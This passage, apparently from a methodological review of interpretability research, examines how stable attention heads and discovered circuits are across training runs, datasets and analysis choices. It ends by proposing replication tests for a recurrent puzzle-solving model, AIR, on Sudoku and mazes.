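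Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways parts of two models can correspond. They can perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, sit at the same depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. Trott considers only the first strictly necessary for two parts to be doing the same thing, but treats the others as extra support.

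Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, a simple pattern that should be useful to almost any language model. The test covered four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released many checkpoints from training, with nine training runs of each size. For each head, Trott averaged the attention from every token to the one before it:

score = Σ (attention from token i to token i − 1) / (n − 1), summed over tokens 2 to n

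The heads appeared at about the same time in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. The curves of the highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise early and then level off will correlate strongly, so the agreement in onset is more informative. The heads' position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

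Given this result, an AIR claim that names layers, such as "L-updates put extra attention on violated cells in layers 2 and 3", could fail in a second run because the same behaviour has moved to layer 1. A researcher should decide beforehand whether that would count as a replication. Changing "in layers 2 and 3" to "in at least one of the last three layers" makes the claim easier to satisfy but also weaker.

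The published averages over eight heads don't depend on the order of the heads, so researchers can compare them directly between runs. Claims about individual heads require matching heads between runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compare a head's attention maps with those of every head in the same layer of another run, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same proportions. They average each pair's similarity over 100 prompts, keep the highest score, and then average these highest scores over all the other runs.

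They applied this to 26 designs of small language models, training each two-, four- or eight-layer design 50 times and each twelve-layer design five times. In the deeper models, heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, the average match was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Longer prompts lowered the scores. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights, raised the scores substantially in the deeper models and barely affected prediction quality.

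The matching score depends partly on how similar the heads within a layer are. If all eight heads looked alike, each would closely match a head in any other run. Bali and colleagues found that heads within the same layer are most alike in the early and late layers, so the dip in the middle layers could partly reflect greater variety among the heads there. Subtracting each head's average similarity to all the candidates from its best-match score would help to separate this variety from instability between runs.

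A model's overall computation can vary less between training runs than its heads do. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more similar between runs than the heads that feed it. They measured the two similarities differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. They also removed heads one at a time and found signs that the unstable heads matter more in later layers, though the correlations were small and noisy. If so, ignoring every head without a match in another run could leave out some important ones.

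None of these models is recurrent, so the results can't predict how stable AIR's heads are. AIR also offers a more demanding test, because each head has two kinds of map:

1. On half of the puzzles, compare the L-update maps of every head in a layer with those of every head in the same layer of a second run.
2. Pair the heads one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. On the other half of the puzzles, compare the H-update maps and the Δ_nbr values within each pair.

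If heads are matched using only their L-update maps, agreement in the H-update would be evidence that the same kind of head switches in the same way in both models. Matching on H-update maps as well would make the test circular, because it would pair heads partly for having the same gap that the test is meant to detect.

A pattern can recur in every training run and still be misinterpreted. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help Pythia models disambiguate words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". In the smallest model, one head sent 76% of its attention from the ambiguous word to the word that clarified it. But the clarifying word always came immediately before the ambiguous one, so a head that attended to the previous token would have looked the same. They separated the two words with a neutral phrase such as "kind of", and also tried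 sentences in which a verb supplied the clue. The heads in the smallest model were highly sensitive to these changes, while several in a larger model were surprisingly robust. Repeating the original test on more training runs would not have revealed the problem, because the flaw was in the test sentences. If the gap in AIR came from comparing an early L-update with a later H-update, it would also reappear in every retrained model.

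### How much depends on the analyst

Researchers have studied the effect of such choices most closely for circuits. A circuit is a set of components, or connections between them, that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. To find one, they typically score each connection by how much the output changes when they replace its signal with the signal from an altered input. They then average the scores over a dataset and keep the connections with the highest scores.

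Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this procedure on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three language models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits A and B with the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of connections in both A and B / number in A, B or both

The mean overlap was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. The overlap was higher with paraphrased prompts (0.799) and with new datasets of the same kind (0.790). Part of the instability comes from the models themselves. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effect of each connection exactly, its standard deviation across inputs was still about half its mean. With the faster approximations that researchers normally use, the standard deviation exceeded the mean.

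Changing the settings had more drastic effects. One task requires the model to name a year later than the one in the prompt. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on this task, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of settings with the median circuit. The lowest overlap was 0.086, and on another task it was 0.071. The published sizes show what the first figure means. One circuit has 10 connections and the other 28, and an overlap of 0.086 implies that they share three:

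3 / (10 + 28 − 3) = 0.086

Some of the difference is due to size alone, since the overlap would be only 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. But the larger circuit lacks seven of the smaller one's ten connections. The two circuits reproduce the full model's answers about equally well, failing on 20% and 19% of the inputs, so performance gives no reason to prefer either.

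Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean overlap above 0.8, over at least 100 resampled datasets, as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. This measure treats trivial and essential connections alike, so a circuit may fail because its trivial connections change even though its essential ones stay the same. Large circuits can pass too easily, because two random selections of 90% of a model's connections would overlap by about 0.82. Small sets can fail over a single change. If a researcher listed the five AIR heads most attentive to violated cells, and one of them changed on resampled puzzles, the overlap would drop to 4/6, or 0.67. The threshold also tests stability only across resampled datasets, so a circuit could pass and still disappear with different settings or in a retrained model.

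*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such differences affect the conclusion someone would write down. The study varied seven choices in the analysis of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a single task, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Every option came from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement.

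Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Holding the evaluation measure constant reduced the disagreement more than any other single change, but only to 59.4%. The particular prompts sampled hardly mattered. The study calls this sampling a seed, but it involved no retraining.

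Much of the 73.2% disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. That figure better measures whether analysts would disagree about where a behaviour is located, and it is still high. Random circuits had 38.2% disagreement under the same conditions, so the discovered circuits do contain information.

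Different circuits may carry out the same computation, which would make disagreement about the components harmless. Bayat Makou and colleagues found examples of this in 2026 and called it phantom specialisation. Mahale responds that the circuits don't behave alike. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, but their overall accuracy would produce almost all of this agreement by chance. This makes it hard to treat them as interchangeable, though it doesn't quite show that they use different mechanisms, because damaging the same mechanism in different ways could also cause different mistakes. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale has registered a plan to test a second model, Pythia-160m, but hasn't run it.

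Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to build stability into the discovery itself. They delete a random part of the dataset, find a circuit in what is left, and repeat this many times. Each component then gets a vote from every repetition. The method includes components that almost always appear, excludes those that almost never do, and makes no decision about the rest. For the decided components, it guarantees the same result for any dataset that differs by up to r added, removed or replaced examples, with

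r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

where τ is the share of votes required and p is the probability of deleting each example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. The guarantee therefore covers small changes to a dataset, and reaching even five requires deleting nine tenths of the examples each time. Anani and colleagues report that the resulting circuits are smaller and often more accurate. But the guarantee doesn't extend to the choice of settings or to retraining.

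The AIR averages don't depend on selecting components, but the conclusions can still depend on the measure. Raw Δ_viol points to layers 1, 2 and 3, while the comparison within the neighbourhood points only to layers 2 and 3.

Applying a version of Mahale's test to AIR would take little work. An analyst could use the first or last L-update, the first or last H-update, and even or odd cycles, and could weight either puzzles or cells equally. That makes 16 defensible analyses of the same attention maps. If all 16 gave a positive Δ_nbr in layer 1, the weakest entry in the Sudoku table would look much more secure, although all 16 would still come from the same trained model.

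### Mazes as a second trial

Researchers can also test the same claim on a different model or task. Shen and colleagues did both, but measured attention only for the change of task. To change the model, they took the symmetric version, in which both updates receive the puzzle, and put a learned marker for L or H at the front of the sequence during each update. This raised the share of Sudokus solved from 52.1% to 58.2%, close to AIR's 60.0%. Measuring Δ_nbr in this model would be valuable because, if its L-updates were also more local, the puzzle input could not explain the difference.

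The maze model shares AIR's design and training recipe but has a different grid, neighbourhood and definition of an error, and the locality gap still has the same sign in every layer. An accident of one training run or a quirk of Sudoku's rows and columns would be unlikely to produce the same sign in both models. This is the best evidence so far that the locality gap comes from the design.

The extra attention to errors, beyond what locality explains, did not recur in mazes, but so much changed from the Sudoku analysis that the result is hard to interpret. The model may have less use for such attention in mazes, as Shen and colleagues suggest, or the measure may have missed it, since a wrong maze cell need not break a visible rule. A visible fault in the decoded path, such as a gap or a dead end, would be a closer counterpart to a Sudoku clash. Testing for extra attention to the cells at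 those faults would show whether the effect is absent from mazes.

If the attention tables describe one run per task, the difference might also come from the training runs rather than the tasks. A second Sudoku model might lack the effect, or a second maze model might show it. The freeze experiment is more informative because it has several runs per task. Freezing z_H reduced the changes in z_L in all three Sudoku runs and increased them in all three maze runs. If the task made no difference, six runs would separate this cleanly by chance about 10% of the time. With five runs per task, the figure would be 0.8%. Shen and colleagues already have five models for each task, so they could make the same comparison for attention to errors without training new ones.
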